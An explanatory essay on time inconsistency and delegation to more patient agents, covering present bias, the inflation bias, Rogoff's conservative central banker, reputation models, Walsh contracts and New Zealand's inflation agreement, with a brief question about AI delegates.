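# Time inconsistency and delegation to agents more patient than their principals

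## What time inconsistency is and why one would delegate to someone more patient

Time inconsistency occurs when the best plan someone can make today is no longer the one they would choose when the time comes to carry it out, even if nothing unexpected has happened. A smoker who resolves to quit after the weekend, but on Monday would rather quit after the next one, is time-inconsistent. So is a government that promises low taxes on new factories but wants to raise those taxes once firms have built them.

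One remedy is for the principal (the person, electorate or government with the stake in the decision) to hand the decision to a delegate who will stick to the plan. The delegate may be a person, an institution or an AI system. The best-known example is the independent central bank, which sets interest rates without taking orders from the government.

People often describe a good delegate as more patient than its principal. Economists measure patience with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a benefit loses weight the later it comes. The discount factor expresses the same preference as a weight between 0 and 1 on the next period relative to this one, and a higher factor means more patience. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the factor is 1/1.05, or about 0.95, and a benefit 25 years away has about 30 per cent of the weight it would have today.

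Whether patience helps depends on where the inconsistency comes from. Sometimes the planner's own preferences change as a date approaches. In other cases the preferences stay the same, and the problem arises because other people act on what they expect the planner to do. The two are easy to confuse because both end in a broken plan. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of that year's economics prize, draws much the same distinction.

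### Preferences that change as the date draws near

Suppose a person values an immediate payment in full and any later payment at half, however distant it is. If she can have 100 today or 120 in a month, she takes the 100, because the 120 is worth only 60 to her. If she can have 100 in twelve months or 120 in thirteen, she prefers the 120, because both are halved and 60 is more than 50. After twelve months, the 100 is immediate, and she switches to it.

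This is present bias, and the standard model of it has two parameters. In 1999 O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, took it over from earlier work by Phelps and Pollak and by Laibson. If $u_t$ is how well things go for the person in period $t$, she maximises

$$u_t + \beta\,(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots)$$

where $\delta$ is the ordinary discount factor and $\beta$, if it is below 1, is the penalty for not being now. In the example $\beta$ is one half and $\delta$ is 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin's own illustration is seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April against eight hours on 15 April. Asked in February, nearly everyone picks the seven hours. On 1 April most people put it off, which in the model (with no other discounting) takes only a $\beta$ below seven eighths.

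Impatience alone does not cause this reversal. Someone who halves the weight of a benefit for every month of delay is far more impatient than the woman above, and also takes 100 today over 120 in a month. But she prefers 100 in twelve months to 120 in thirteen as well, so a year later she has no reason to change her mind. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a consumer who spreads a fixed stock over time and can reconsider at any moment. He showed that such a consumer will stick to the original plan only if she discounts at a constant rate, however steep, because only then does the relative weight of any two dates stay the same as they approach.

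Strotz saw two sensible responses for people who know they will not follow their ideal plan. They can choose the best plan they will actually follow, or they can bind themselves in advance. His examples of binding include insurance policies, Christmas savings clubs and, closest to the delegation discussed here, the financial managers whom actors and other high earners hired to run their money. He thought people would bind themselves far more often if they were more certain of their future tastes and opportunities, since uncertainty makes it valuable to keep options open.

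A person has to foresee her own time inconsistency to want to delegate or otherwise bind herself. O'Donoghue and Rabin call people who foresee it "sophisticated" and people who expect to behave tomorrow as they would like today "naive". Foresight can backfire, though, if a person has no way to bind herself. When the temptation is an immediate reward, a sophisticated person knows she will give in at the end, so she sees no point in resisting just before then. The same reasoning applies to each earlier moment, so she gives in early. In their model, even a slight present bias can then do her serious harm, whereas a naive person holds out longer because she overestimates her future restraint.

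It is unclear which of a person's successive selves the delegate should serve. O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer the "long-run perspective", meaning how the person would now want to behave in the future. Strotz was less sure that the question has an answer, since he saw a person over time as, in effect, many people with competing claims. In practice, he suggested trusting Mr Smith to divide resources between his 1960 and 1970 selves, provided that the commitment did not take effect for a couple of years. He was concerned about decisions that bring an immediate benefit but a later loss.

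On that view, the case for a patient delegate is fairly straightforward. She applies the weights the principal already uses for distant dates and gives no extra weight to the principal's present. The only patience she needs is a $\beta$ of 1. If her $\delta$ is also higher than the principal's, she may save more than the principal wanted at any date, including dates when the principal wasn't tempted to spend.

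### When other people act on what they expect

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) described a problem that arises even if everyone agrees on the goal and nobody's preferences change. Suppose it is best that no one builds on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. If the government announced that it would not protect any houses, and people believed it, they would build elsewhere. But people don't believe it, because they can work out what the government will want to do once the houses are built. They therefore build on the flood plain, and the government builds the levees.

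Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everybody use it freely, because a patent only restricts supply. But inventors who expect to lose their patents do not invent. The Academy added a tax version. A government that cannot bind itself will tax existing capital as heavily as possible, since the tax cannot reduce what people have already accumulated, and savers who expect this save nothing. In each case the government wants what its citizens want, but its citizens end up worse off than if it had been unable to reconsider.

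Time inconsistency can arise with only two periods. In the first, people make decisions $x_1$ based partly on the policy $\pi_2$ they expect in the second. A government that chooses $\pi_2$ in advance considers its effect on $x_1$, but one that chooses $\pi_2$ in the second period does not, because $x_1$ has already happened. The two choices are the same only if the expected policy does not affect people's decisions or those decisions do not affect welfare.

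Kydland and Prescott wrote that the reason such policies fall short "is not due to myopia", since the policymaker they describe takes the whole future into account. Their case for restraining policymakers also did not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil". A perfectly patient, well-informed and benevolent planner faces the same problem.

### Whether patience helps

Some invented numbers show how little can be taken for granted. Let the houses on the flood plain be worth 10 to their builders, let levees cost 15, and let an unprotected flood a year after the levee decision do damage of 20. With little or no discounting, houses plus levees are a net loss, so no one should build. Now put in charge a delegate with a discount factor of 0.95. Once the houses stand, she compares levees at 15 with damage weighted at 19, and builds the levees. Builders foresee it and move in. A much less patient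 official, with a factor of 0.7, would weigh the damage at 14 and leave the owners to it, and so nobody would settle there in the first place. Patience makes this case worse. (A factor of 0.7 is absurdly impatient for a government, and nobody should want such an official for other reasons.)

A patient official may keep patents that an impatient one would cancel, if the public remembers past conduct. Suppose cancelling all existing patents brings a one-time gain of 100, but inventors never trust the government again, which causes a loss of 10 a year from next year onwards. At a discount rate $r$, the present value of that loss is $10/r$. An official who discounts at 5 per cent values the loss at 200 and keeps the patents, while one who discounts at 20 per cent values it at 50 and cancels them. Barro (1984), in *Rules versus Discretion*, found a similar result for monetary policy: when the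 public's expectations depend on past conduct, a policymaker with a higher discount rate ends up closer to the bad outcome. He did not think reputation could reliably replace a binding rule, because many patterns of public expectation can sustain themselves and it is unclear how an economy would settle on the best one.

A patient delegate therefore directly addresses present bias, but helps with the expectations problem only under certain conditions, if at all, because that problem depends on whether people believe the plan. Kydland and Prescott proposed rules simple enough that anyone could see a breach, rather than a special delegate. They suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years.

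Popular explanations tend to blur this distinction. Strotz opened his paper with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him to the mast, and a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2024) used the same scene to explain how mandates keep central banks from giving in to short-term desires. The scene fits a man whose desires change when he hears the Sirens, but it fits the flood-plain government poorly, because that government's desires have not changed and building the levees really is the best option left. Politicians may have both problems at once, when an election is close and the public has learned to discount their promises. It then matters which problem a given delegate is meant to fix.

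### Binding the delegate, and leaving it free

Commitment is any arrangement that prevents or penalizes later departures from a plan. Under discretion, one instead chooses whatever seems best in each period. Barro compared commitment to a contract that fixes future actions, possibly with different actions for different circumstances. Under discretion, he remarked, people promise only to do whatever will suit them later, so the promise is easy to enforce. Passing a law does not always create a binding commitment. Barro noted that the Gold Standard Act did not protect Americans who held gold or had contracts denominated in gold when the government changed course in 1933.

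Delegation falls between the two, and how it works depends on what the delegate may decide. Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* (1994) introduced the now standard distinction between goal independence and instrument independence. A central bank has goal independence if it can set the final aims of policy, for instance by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has instrument independence if it can choose how to reach its aims, whoever set them. New Zealand's central bank had only instrument independence, because a contract with the government specified its goals. A bank ordered to make the money supply grow at a given rate would have neither.

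Debelle and Fischer also pointed out that time inconsistency was first an argument for a monetary rule, which needs no independent bank. The economist Kenneth Rogoff later argued for a delegate with its own judgement, proposing in 1985 that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. A stronger dislike of inflation is different from a lower discount rate. Debelle and Fischer say this banker has instrument independence but not goal independence, since the principal sets the goals by choosing the person.

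### Three meanings of a longer horizon

"Longer horizon" is a common shorthand for what such delegates have, and it covers at least three separate properties.

A delegate may value later outcomes more than its principal does, which is patience in the sense used so far. It may also plan further ahead, working through consequences ten years out where its principal stops at two, or stay in office longer. A delegate can easily have one of these traits without the others. For example, a consultant on a three-month contract may care a great deal about 2060, and an official with a job for life may habitually procrastinate.

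Planning ahead is what people most often mistake for patience. In a footnote, Strotz allowed for a planning horizon that moves forward with the calendar, with no weight given to benefits beyond it. Suppose a planner with such a horizon has 90 units of a resource to use up, looks three years ahead and cares equally about each of those years. She plans to use 30 units a year. After one year she has 60 left, but her window now includes a fourth year, so she cuts back to 20. She has broken her plan without discounting anything within her window. With a ten-year window, she would plan to use 9 units a year and cut back to 8.1 after the first. The longer window makes the revision smaller but no later, and it doesn't make her care more about the years she could already see.

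Long tenure gives a delegate time to build a reputation and to suffer for losing it, which the patent example relied on. By itself it does not remove the temptation to break a promise to respect patents, because whoever is in office ten years later faces the same finished inventions, whether or not she made the promise.

An AI system could have any of these properties without the others. Its developers might train it to give weight to distant results, make it good at long plans, or leave it running for years, so a principal who asks for "a longer horizon" has not specified which of these it wants. When should a principal delegate a decision to an agent more patient than itself? Economists have worked out an answer for savers and central banks, but does it still hold if the agent is an AI?

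## The inflation bias and the conservative central banker

Monetary policy has the same problem as Kydland and Prescott's flood plain, with surprise inflation in place of the levees. A central bank would like people to expect low inflation. But once they have signed wage contracts on that basis, a little extra inflation makes their labour cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more and output rises. People can foresee this, so they expect high inflation from the start, and the bank has to deliver it to avoid a recession. In *Thank you, John*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, Waller (2025) described the result as high inflation with no extra output or employment.

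Economists call the excess the inflation bias. It arises because the public expects a policymaker with discretion to try to surprise it.

### Deriving the bias

Let $p$ be inflation, $p_e$ the inflation people expected when they signed their contracts, $y$ output and $y_n$ its normal level. Output is then

$$y = y_n + a(p - p_e) + e$$

where $a$ is the strength of the effect of surprise inflation and $e$ is a shock, such as a jump in the oil price, that averages zero. Society's loss in each period is

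$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^2 + w\,(y - y_n - k)^2\right]$$

People want zero inflation and output $k$ above normal. The weight $w$ measures how much they mind missing the output goal relative to the inflation goal.

The bias depends entirely on $k$. A government may want output above its normal level because, as Barro and Gordon (1981) pointed out in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, so normal output is lower than people would collectively like. They doubted that a government that has to fund its spending could remove all such distortions. If it could, $k$ would be zero, and Rogoff (1986), in *Reputational Constraints on Monetary Policy*, confirms that the problem would disappear.

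The public forms its expectation first, then the shock arrives, and then the policymaker sees the shock and picks $p$. (Real central banks influence inflation only indirectly and with a delay, which the model ignores.) Under discretion the policymaker takes $p_e$ as given and raises inflation until the cost of a little more equals the benefit of the extra output. This gives

$$p = \frac{wa^2 p_e + wak - wae}{1 + wa^2}$$

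With $a = 1$, $w = 1$, $k = 2$ and no shock, and with inflation and output in percentage points, the policymaker chooses inflation of $(p_e + 2)/2$. If people expect zero inflation, the policymaker picks 1 per cent. If they expect 1 per cent they get 1.5, and if they expect 1.5 they get 1.75. Expectation and outcome agree only at 2 per cent. The policymaker could still surprise people then but no longer wants to, because inflation is already so high that the harm from raising it further would cancel the gain in output.

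For the general case, average both sides of the equation and require people to be right on average. The result is $p_e = wak$, and substituting it back gives

$$p = wak - \frac{wa}{1+wa^2}\,e, \qquad y = y_n + \frac{e}{1+wa^2}$$

Average inflation is $wak$, and average output is exactly normal. The desire for extra output, $k$, has raised inflation and done nothing for output.

The one merit of discretion is that the policymaker offsets part of every shock. A policymaker who could commit would keep this response and drop the constant term $wak$. If the shock has a variance of 4, so that a typical one moves output by 2 per cent, society's expected loss is 5 under discretion and 3 under full commitment. It would be 2 if the policymaker could promise low inflation, be believed, and break the promise every time. Barro called these outcomes the third best, the second best and the first best, and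 argued that the temptation to pursue the first best makes the second best unattainable.

Besides raising output, surprise inflation erodes the real value of government debt, which works like a tax that people can't avoid once they hold the bonds. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the outstanding American debt at about $1 trillion in 1981, so one extra percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government, more than the $8 billion the Federal Reserve earned from creating money that year. A policymaker with no interest in raising employment could therefore still be tempted to create surprise inflation, and bondholders who foresaw this would demand higher interest rates.

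This model is very simple, but a similar bias arises in a richer one. Afrouzi, Halac and Rogoff, in *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, study a central bank that cannot commit in a standard modern model, where firms have some market power and change their prices only occasionally. They find that long-run inflation rises when the economy's distortions permanently worsen, much as a larger $k$ raises it here, and that the welfare loss compared with inflation targeting is large.

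### Rogoff's banker

The obvious remedy is a law that tells the central bank exactly how to respond to each shock. Rogoff explained why this is hard in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a paper for the American Economic Association's meetings in December 1986. Nobody drafting such a law in 1960 would have known how to handle an oil shock. A vague emergency clause invites abuse, and a very detailed law is hard for the public to check. A law that always fixes inflation at zero is easy to check, but output then absorbs every shock, which gives a loss of 4 in the example.

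Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, worked out what happens when a government appoints his inflation-averse banker. In the notation used here, she minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^2 + v\,(y - y_n - k)^2\right]$$

with a weight $v$ on output that is lower than society's $w$. She has full discretion, and she would like output to be above normal just as everyone else would. She simply cares less about it, and the public knows this. Average inflation falls from $wak$ to $vak$. Economists call her "conservative", which in this literature refers only to her dislike of inflation.

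The drawback is that she also does less to offset shocks. Suppose an oil shock would cut output by 2 per cent if inflation did not change. With $v = 1$, the same weight on output as society's, the banker lets inflation rise from 2 to 3 per cent and output falls by only 1 per cent. With $v = 0.3$, inflation rises from 0.6 to about 1.1 per cent and output falls by about 1.5 per cent. With $v = 0$, inflation stays at zero and output falls by the full 2 per cent.

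To find the best banker, measure her results by society's loss, not her own. If $s^2$ is the variance of the shock, the expected loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[wk^2 + v^2a^2k^2 + s^2\,\frac{w + v^2a^2}{(1+va^2)^2}\right]$$

The term $wk^2$ is the cost of never getting the extra output people want, and no appointment can change it. The term $v^2a^2k^2$ is the cost of average inflation, and the remainder is the cost of shocks. In the example these come to:

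| Who sets inflation | Average inflation (%) | Loss from missing extra output | Loss from average inflation | Loss from shocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker with society's weight ($v = 1$) | 2.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Banker with $v = 0.3$ | 0.6 | 2.00 | 0.18 | 1.29 | 3.47 |
| Banker who cares only about inflation ($v = 0$) | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Full commitment | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

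The best weight is always strictly between 0 and $w$. A banker with $v = w$ already responds to shocks as society would like, so making her slightly more averse to inflation does almost no harm there, while every cut in the average inflation rate is worth having. At the other extreme, average inflation is zero, so letting it rise slightly costs next to nothing and some response to shocks becomes possible. The exact condition comes from setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero:

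$$k^2 v = s^2\,\frac{w - v}{(1+va^2)^3}$$

As $v$ goes from 0 to $w$, the left side rises from zero and the right side falls to zero, so they meet once in between, at about 0.31 in the example. This matches the result in Rogoff's abstract that the ideal agent places "a large, but finite, weight on inflation".

The larger the shocks to the economy, the less conservative she should be. If the shock variance is 1 instead of 4, the best $v$ falls to about 0.14, and if it is 16, the best $v$ rises to about 0.53. Once the variance is above 8, a banker who cares only about inflation is worse than no special banker. Rogoff gave the example of a country that must prepare for a war and needs to inflate away part of its debt, and said that a central bank that refused to do so might cause great harm.

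### Keeping her in the job

Suppose the banker with $v = 0.3$ is in office, people expect 0.6 per cent inflation and there is no shock. Society's loss is 2.18 if she delivers 0.6 per cent. If the legislature could step in, it would choose 1.3 per cent and cut the loss to 1.69. So it has good reason to complain that she is too strict, even though it appointed her for that. But if people expected it to step in, they would expect 2 per cent inflation, and the appointment would have achieved nothing.

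That is why Waller said the catch in Rogoff's proposal is that nobody must be able to fire the banker for doing what she was appointed to do. In Rogoff's 1986 account, this protection only has to outlast the period for which people are forming expectations, and committee hearings and debates may be slow enough to ensure that. He took seriously the objection that a government will always overrule a central bank that really acts against its wishes, and he admitted that there was not yet a satisfactory theory of legislative delay. He suggested that somebody in the legislature usually has a motive to stall, because surprise inflation helps debtors and hurts creditors.

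Another objection, which Rogoff attributed to the economist Matthew Canzoneri, is that the public cannot see a banker's preferences. Rogoff replied that people can make a reasonable guess from a candidate's career, past statements and friends. The scheme would still lower expected inflation if it drew on a pool of people likely to be strict. This seems right, though the gain would be smaller and less certain than the example suggests.

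A more basic doubt is whether central bankers are tempted at all. Mishkin, in *Improving the Use of Discretion*, does not believe that they want to abandon a good plan, since they know that higher inflation does not lower unemployment in the long run. But the policymaker in the model knows this too and is still tempted under discretion, because each choice concerns only the current period, when expectations are already fixed. Mishkin's point has more force if it is about what central bankers want, since one who no longer aims for extra output has a $k$ of zero and no bias. He also thinks that central bankers tend to be too conservative and worry too little about inflation being too low. If so, appointing a stricter one would make things worse.

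In theory, the inflation bias has other cures. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that, under some conditions, a suitable inflation target or contract can reach the full-commitment loss, here 3, without weakening the response to shocks. In *Discussion of "Lessons for the FOMC's Monetary Policy Strategy"*, slides for a Federal Reserve conference, Rogoff (2025) still called conservative central bankers the most robust design, arguing that any framework has to survive political pressure.

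### Where patience does the work

Rogoff's remedy does not involve patience. Suppose a banker puts the same weight on output as society does and cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. She still produces 2 per cent inflation and a loss of 5, as an impatient banker would. Her choice today has no effect on what people expect tomorrow, so tomorrow's losses are the same whatever she does, and how heavily she weighs them doesn't matter. Barro and Gordon noted that the discount factor likewise has no effect on the outcome in their own model of discretion.

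It starts to matter when people remember. Barro and Gordon used a simpler loss for this case,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}p^2 - b\,(p - p_e)$$

in which each point of surprise inflation brings a constant benefit $b$. With no memory, the policymaker chooses $p = b$ and people expect it, so $b$ is also the inflation rate under discretion. Let it be 6 per cent.

Now suppose the policymaker announces a lower rate $p$, and people believe it as long as inflation matched their expectation in the previous period. If she breaks her word, they expect the full 6 per cent for one period and then trust her again. Her best way of cheating is to go straight to $b$. The gain from doing so, which Barro and Gordon call the temptation, is

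$$\tfrac{1}{2}(b - p)^2$$

Her punishment is one period at the discretionary rate instead of the promised one. It comes a period later, so she multiplies it by her discount factor $q$:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,(b^2 - p^2)$$

She keeps her promise if the punishment is at least as large as the temptation. Both expressions contain the factor $b - p$, and cancelling it leaves $b - p \le q(b + p)$. The lowest inflation rate she can credibly promise is therefore

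$$p = b\,\frac{1-q}{1+q}$$

At $q = 0.5$ this is 2 per cent, and at $q = 0.9$ it is about 0.3 per cent. Zero is out of reach for any $q$ below 1. If she promised zero, the temptation would be 18 and the punishment only 18 times $q$. (This depends on the form of the loss, and Barro and Gordon say that with other forms zero may be sustainable.)

A discount factor of 0.5, which with a period of one year means a discount rate of 100 per cent, is more plausible once job security is taken into account. Barro and Gordon observed that a chance of the game ending works like a higher discount rate. Take an official who discounts at 5 per cent a year but has an even chance of losing her job each year, and who does not care about inflation after she leaves. Her effective discount factor is about 0.48, and the lowest inflation she can credibly promise is 2.1 per cent. If she were certain to stay, it would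 be about 0.15 per cent. Job security has the same effect as patience, which is one reason Rogoff suggested long terms for central bank governors. A known final date is worse than an uncertain one, because nobody can punish a breach in the last period, and in the basic model promises in every earlier period then lose credibility too.

Waller was uneasy about relying on individuals for credibility. As a graduate student in 1983, he wondered what would happen to the Federal Reserve's credibility when its chairman, Paul Volcker, left. He later proposed a policy board whose members serve long, staggered terms and cannot be removed by the government.

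The formula also depends on how long people distrust the central bank after it breaks a promise. If one breach destroyed trust for good, the same algebra would give a lowest rate of $b(1 - 2q)$, or zero once $q$ reaches 0.5. In that case the official facing an even chance of dismissal could promise about 0.3 per cent instead of 2.1. Barro and Gordon found that harsher punishment always looks better in their model, because in equilibrium nobody cheats and so nobody is punished. In reality inflation also rises through bad luck. Permanent distrust then does too much harm, because people who cannot tell bad luck from cheating will sometimes punish an honest central bank.

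Barro's doubt about reputation applies to a patient central bank too. With $q = 0.9$, any inflation rate from 0.3 to 6 per cent can be an equilibrium, including the rate that would prevail if reputation had no effect. More patience lowers the bottom of this range but does not determine which rate will prevail. Barro and Gordon assume that the policymaker announces the best rate and people go along with it. Rogoff thought this assumption too convenient, and argued that reputation models replace a problem of cooperation with one of coordination.

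### Averse to inflation, not patient

Rogoff distinguished conservative delegates from patient ones. After describing the conservative banker in his 1986 paper, he added that where reputation matters, "it could also pay to appoint" a banker with an exceptionally low discount rate. The two remedies can be used separately or together. In Barro and Gordon's model, a banker who put twice as much weight on inflation would halve the lowest sustainable rate at every level of patience.

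A banker can be too averse to inflation, as the table shows, but in the reputation model she cannot be too patient. The lowest inflation rate she can promise keeps falling as $q$ approaches 1, and nothing gets worse. But this banker decides only inflation, so she cannot save too much.

The central bank is therefore weaker than its reputation suggests as a precedent for delegating to someone more patient. Rogoff's result supports choosing a delegate with different goals, and it would hold even if the banker were no more patient than the voters. The support for patience comes from Barro and Gordon, and it depends on people noticing a broken promise, remembering it for long enough, and believing the promise of low inflation in the first place.

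## Choosing a delegate's preferences or paying it for results

Rogoff's banker reduces the inflation bias but responds less to shocks. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, suggested appointing someone who shares the public's preferences and giving her a contract that lowers her pay as inflation rises. In theory, this removes the whole bias, and she still responds to shocks as society would want.

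### A charge on every point of inflation

Take a banker with society's weight $w$ on output, and charge her $t$ for each percentage point of inflation, measured in the same units as the loss. She now minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^2 + w\,(y - y_n - k)^2\right] + t\,p$$

She still has full discretion and still takes expected inflation as given, so she chooses

$$p = \frac{wa^2 p_e + wak - t - wae}{1 + wa^2}$$

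Averaging both sides, as before, gives $p_e = wak - t$. The bias disappears if the government sets $t = wak$, and what remains is

$$p = -\frac{wa}{1+wa^2}\,e$$

which is exactly what a policymaker who could commit would do.

In the running example ($a = 1$, $w = 1$, $k = 2$), the charge is 2 per point of inflation. If people expect zero inflation, a small surprise would bring a benefit of 2 per point through higher output. The charge offsets this benefit, so the central banker leaves inflation at zero. If an oil shock would otherwise cut output by 2 per cent, she lets inflation rise to 1 per cent, and output falls by only 1 per cent. Society's expected loss is 3, against 5 without a remedy and 3.47 with a banker whose weight on output is 0.3.

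A flat charge is enough because the temptation to inflate is equally strong whatever the shock. In a second paper, *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, Walsh (1995) attributed the bias to a central bank that systematically understates the harm from faster money growth. The charge makes up the difference, much as a tax on smoke makes a factory take account of the harm to its neighbours. It must also work in reverse, paying the central banker a bonus when inflation is below zero.

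Walsh stressed that a contract based on inflation alone is optimal only if the banker weighs output against inflation as society does. Suppose a government appointed the banker with a weight of 0.3 on output and also charged her 2 per point of inflation. Average inflation would be 0.6 minus 2, or −1.4 per cent. A charge of 0.6 would bring the average back to zero, but she would still do too little to offset shocks.

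### A target set too low on purpose

Lars Svensson, in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, showed that a government can get the same result without fining anyone. It gives the central bank an inflation target equal to the best inflation rate minus the bias. In the example that is 0 minus 2, and a banker who regards −2 per cent as ideal minimises

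$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p+2)^2 + w\,(y-y_n-k)^2\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p^2 + w\,(y-y_n-k)^2\right] + 2p + 2$$

The right-hand side is Walsh's contract plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect what she does.

She therefore delivers zero inflation on average, two points above her target. Svensson accepted that inflation may exceed such targets on average and that they may not be fully credible, but thought them much easier to introduce than contracts. Such targets are awkward to combine with punishment for missing them, though, because a government that dismissed this banker for overshooting −2 per cent would be punishing her for delivering the inflation it wanted.

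### When the bias or the banker is uncertain

Both schemes require the government to know the size of the bias when it sets the terms. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored*, studied a bias that varies because wage-setters learn something about a coming shock before they sign their contracts. They found that a conservative banker can then be worth having even if the government can also use an inflation contract, an inflation target or an employment target.

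A simplified version shows why. Suppose $k$ is 1 in half of all years and 3 in the other half, so it still averages 2, and wage-setters know its value when they sign. The banker's contract cannot depend on $k$, because nobody can measure normal output well enough to settle a dispute about $k$. With a charge of 2, average inflation is −1 per cent when $k$ is 1 and +1 per cent when $k$ is 3. These swings add 0.5 to society's expected loss. A banker who puts less weight on output, with the charge reduced to match, makes the swings smaller but does less to offset shocks. The best weight is about 0.53, which cuts the combined loss from swings and shocks from 1.5 to about 1.23.

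Persson and Tabellini, who had extended Walsh's result in 1993, reached a similar result using contracts in *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited* (2024). They looked for the best contract that cannot refer to particular shocks. When the bias varies enough, the government should add a penalty that grows with the square of inflation's distance from a target rate. This penalty has the same effect as making the banker care less about output. A government that cannot find a conservative banker can therefore use a contract to make a banker act like one, though she will respond too little to shocks, as Rogoff's banker does.

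The banker's preferences may be uncertain too. Suppose she cares either half as much about inflation as society does or one and a half times as much, and nobody knows which. With a charge of 2 and no shock, she delivers zero inflation in either case. With a target of −2, she delivers about 0.9 per cent if she cares less than society and about −0.3 per cent if she cares more. The strength of the target's incentive depends on how much she cares about hitting it, so misjudging her preferences makes the incentive too weak or too strong.

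Beetsma and Jensen, in *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences*, likewise found that the best linear contract does better than the best target when preferences are uncertain, and that combining the two does better still. A Bank of England paper, *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, also found that the contract does better than the target. Unlike Beetsma and Jensen, it found that the best target depends on how uncertain the preferences are, while the best contract does not.

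Neither scheme corrects how such a banker responds to shocks. After the oil shock in the example, inflation under the contract rises to 1.3 per cent with the laxer type and 0.8 per cent with the stricter type. Society would prefer 1 per cent. Beetsma and Jensen found that penalties on the square of inflation help somewhat, but that the extra variability may still outweigh the benefits of delegation. That seems a more serious problem for the contract than the availability of the target as an alternative.

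### Money and dismissal

The size of the charge also depends on how much the banker cares about her pay. If she gives it half the weight assumed so far, the government has to charge 4 per point instead of 2. If she cares only about the public good, she ignores the contract and the full bias returns.

Chortareas and Miller (2000), in *Monetary Policy Delegation, Contract Costs, and Contract Targets*, found that if the government also cares about the cost of the contract, it sets the charge too low and may leave up to half of the bias in place. This is easiest to see if the charge is treated as revenue. At a charge of $t$ per point, average inflation in the example is $2 - t$, so the government collects $t(2-t)$ on average. This revenue is highest at $t = 1$, where inflation is still 1 per cent.

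But a banker who expects to pay fines every year will want a higher salary before she takes the job. In *The Walsh contract for central bankers proves optimal after all!* (2007), Chortareas and Miller concluded that Walsh's contract is best even for a government that cares about cost, provided the terms must be good enough for the banker to accept. Their earlier paper also proposed charging her for output above its normal level, which would address the cause of the bias rather than its symptom. Someone would have to certify what normal output was, however, which raises the measurement problem again.

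The incentive doesn't have to be money. Walsh pointed out that a dismissal rule can have the same effect as the best contract. The government announces that it will fire the banker if inflation passes a critical level. It may later be glad that she inflated, but it loses little by firing her if it has other candidates, and it wants the next banker to take the threat seriously.

However, a government that picks a delegate for her preferences, as with Rogoff's banker, should make her hard to remove, while one that relies on results needs to be able to dismiss her when they are bad. Walsh criticized the plans for the European Central Bank on these grounds, because its board members were to serve non-renewable eight-year terms. Long single terms limit politicians' influence over the board, but they also remove one way of holding it to account.

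### What a contract has to cover now

Walsh's contract assumes that a central bank can always steer inflation with its interest rate. That has often been untrue since the 2008 financial crisis, because interest rates cannot fall far below zero. Once rates are at zero in a slump, higher expected inflation helps the economy by making borrowing cheaper in real terms. People would expect more inflation if the central bank allowed more of it in normal times. But a bank with discretion ignores this benefit when it sets rates in normal times, just as it ignores the harm done by high expectations in the original model.

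In Persson and Tabellini's 2024 model, these two credibility problems push inflation in opposite directions, so the best contract may charge the banker for inflation or reward her for it. For illustration, they assume that rates are stuck at zero a quarter of the time and that the best inflation rate is 2 per cent. The two problems then cancel if the traditional bias is about 0.6 percentage points. The target for normal times should be about 2.5 per cent, and it reaches 3 only if rates are stuck more than 40 per cent of the time or the slumps are deeper. These figures are rough. In the model, a slump this year doesn't make one next year more likely, but Persson and Tabellini say Japan's experience suggests it does.

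They also argue that the contract should hold the central bank responsible for inflation only when interest rates are above zero, because it has little control over inflation when they are at zero. But central banks with rates at zero have turned to other tools, chiefly large bond purchases, which may raise the risk of a later financial crisis. If the bank doesn't fully weigh that risk, a contract that mentions only inflation gives it an incentive to buy too much. Persson and Tabellini suggest adding financial stability to the mandate, though they admit that it is harder to hold a bank to account for this.

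Few governments would pay by formula anyway, and Persson and Tabellini think that reputation probably matters much more than money to the experts who run central banks. In their view, an effective contract would require inflation to stay close to target on average over, say, four years, with a public explanation of large misses and regular reviews by outsiders. Sweden's parliament has commissioned four such reviews. Persson and Tabellini think the government or parliament should write the terms rather than the central bank, although the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and Sweden's Riksbank all set their own targets.

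Walsh had argued that a conservative banker would like to hand policy to someone more conservative still, for the same reason that society appoints Rogoff's conservative banker. If she can choose the measure she is judged by, she ends up choosing inflation alone, however much society cares about unemployment.

### New Zealand's agreement

The closest thing to a real contract came from New Zealand. An act of 1989, which had support from both major parties and took effect in February 1990, made price stability the Reserve Bank's primary function. Nobody could become governor without signing a Policy Targets Agreement with the finance minister. The first agreement, in March 1990, committed Governor Don Brash to inflation between 0 and 2 per cent. The governor alone was responsible for meeting the target, and the government could remove him if he failed.

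The agreement allowed exceptions for events such as swings in import and export prices, changes in indirect taxes, natural disasters and livestock disease. These are all supply shocks, and under the theory inflation should be allowed to move in response to them. The minister and the governor could change the target, but only in writing and in public. Within these limits Brash could run policy as he liked.

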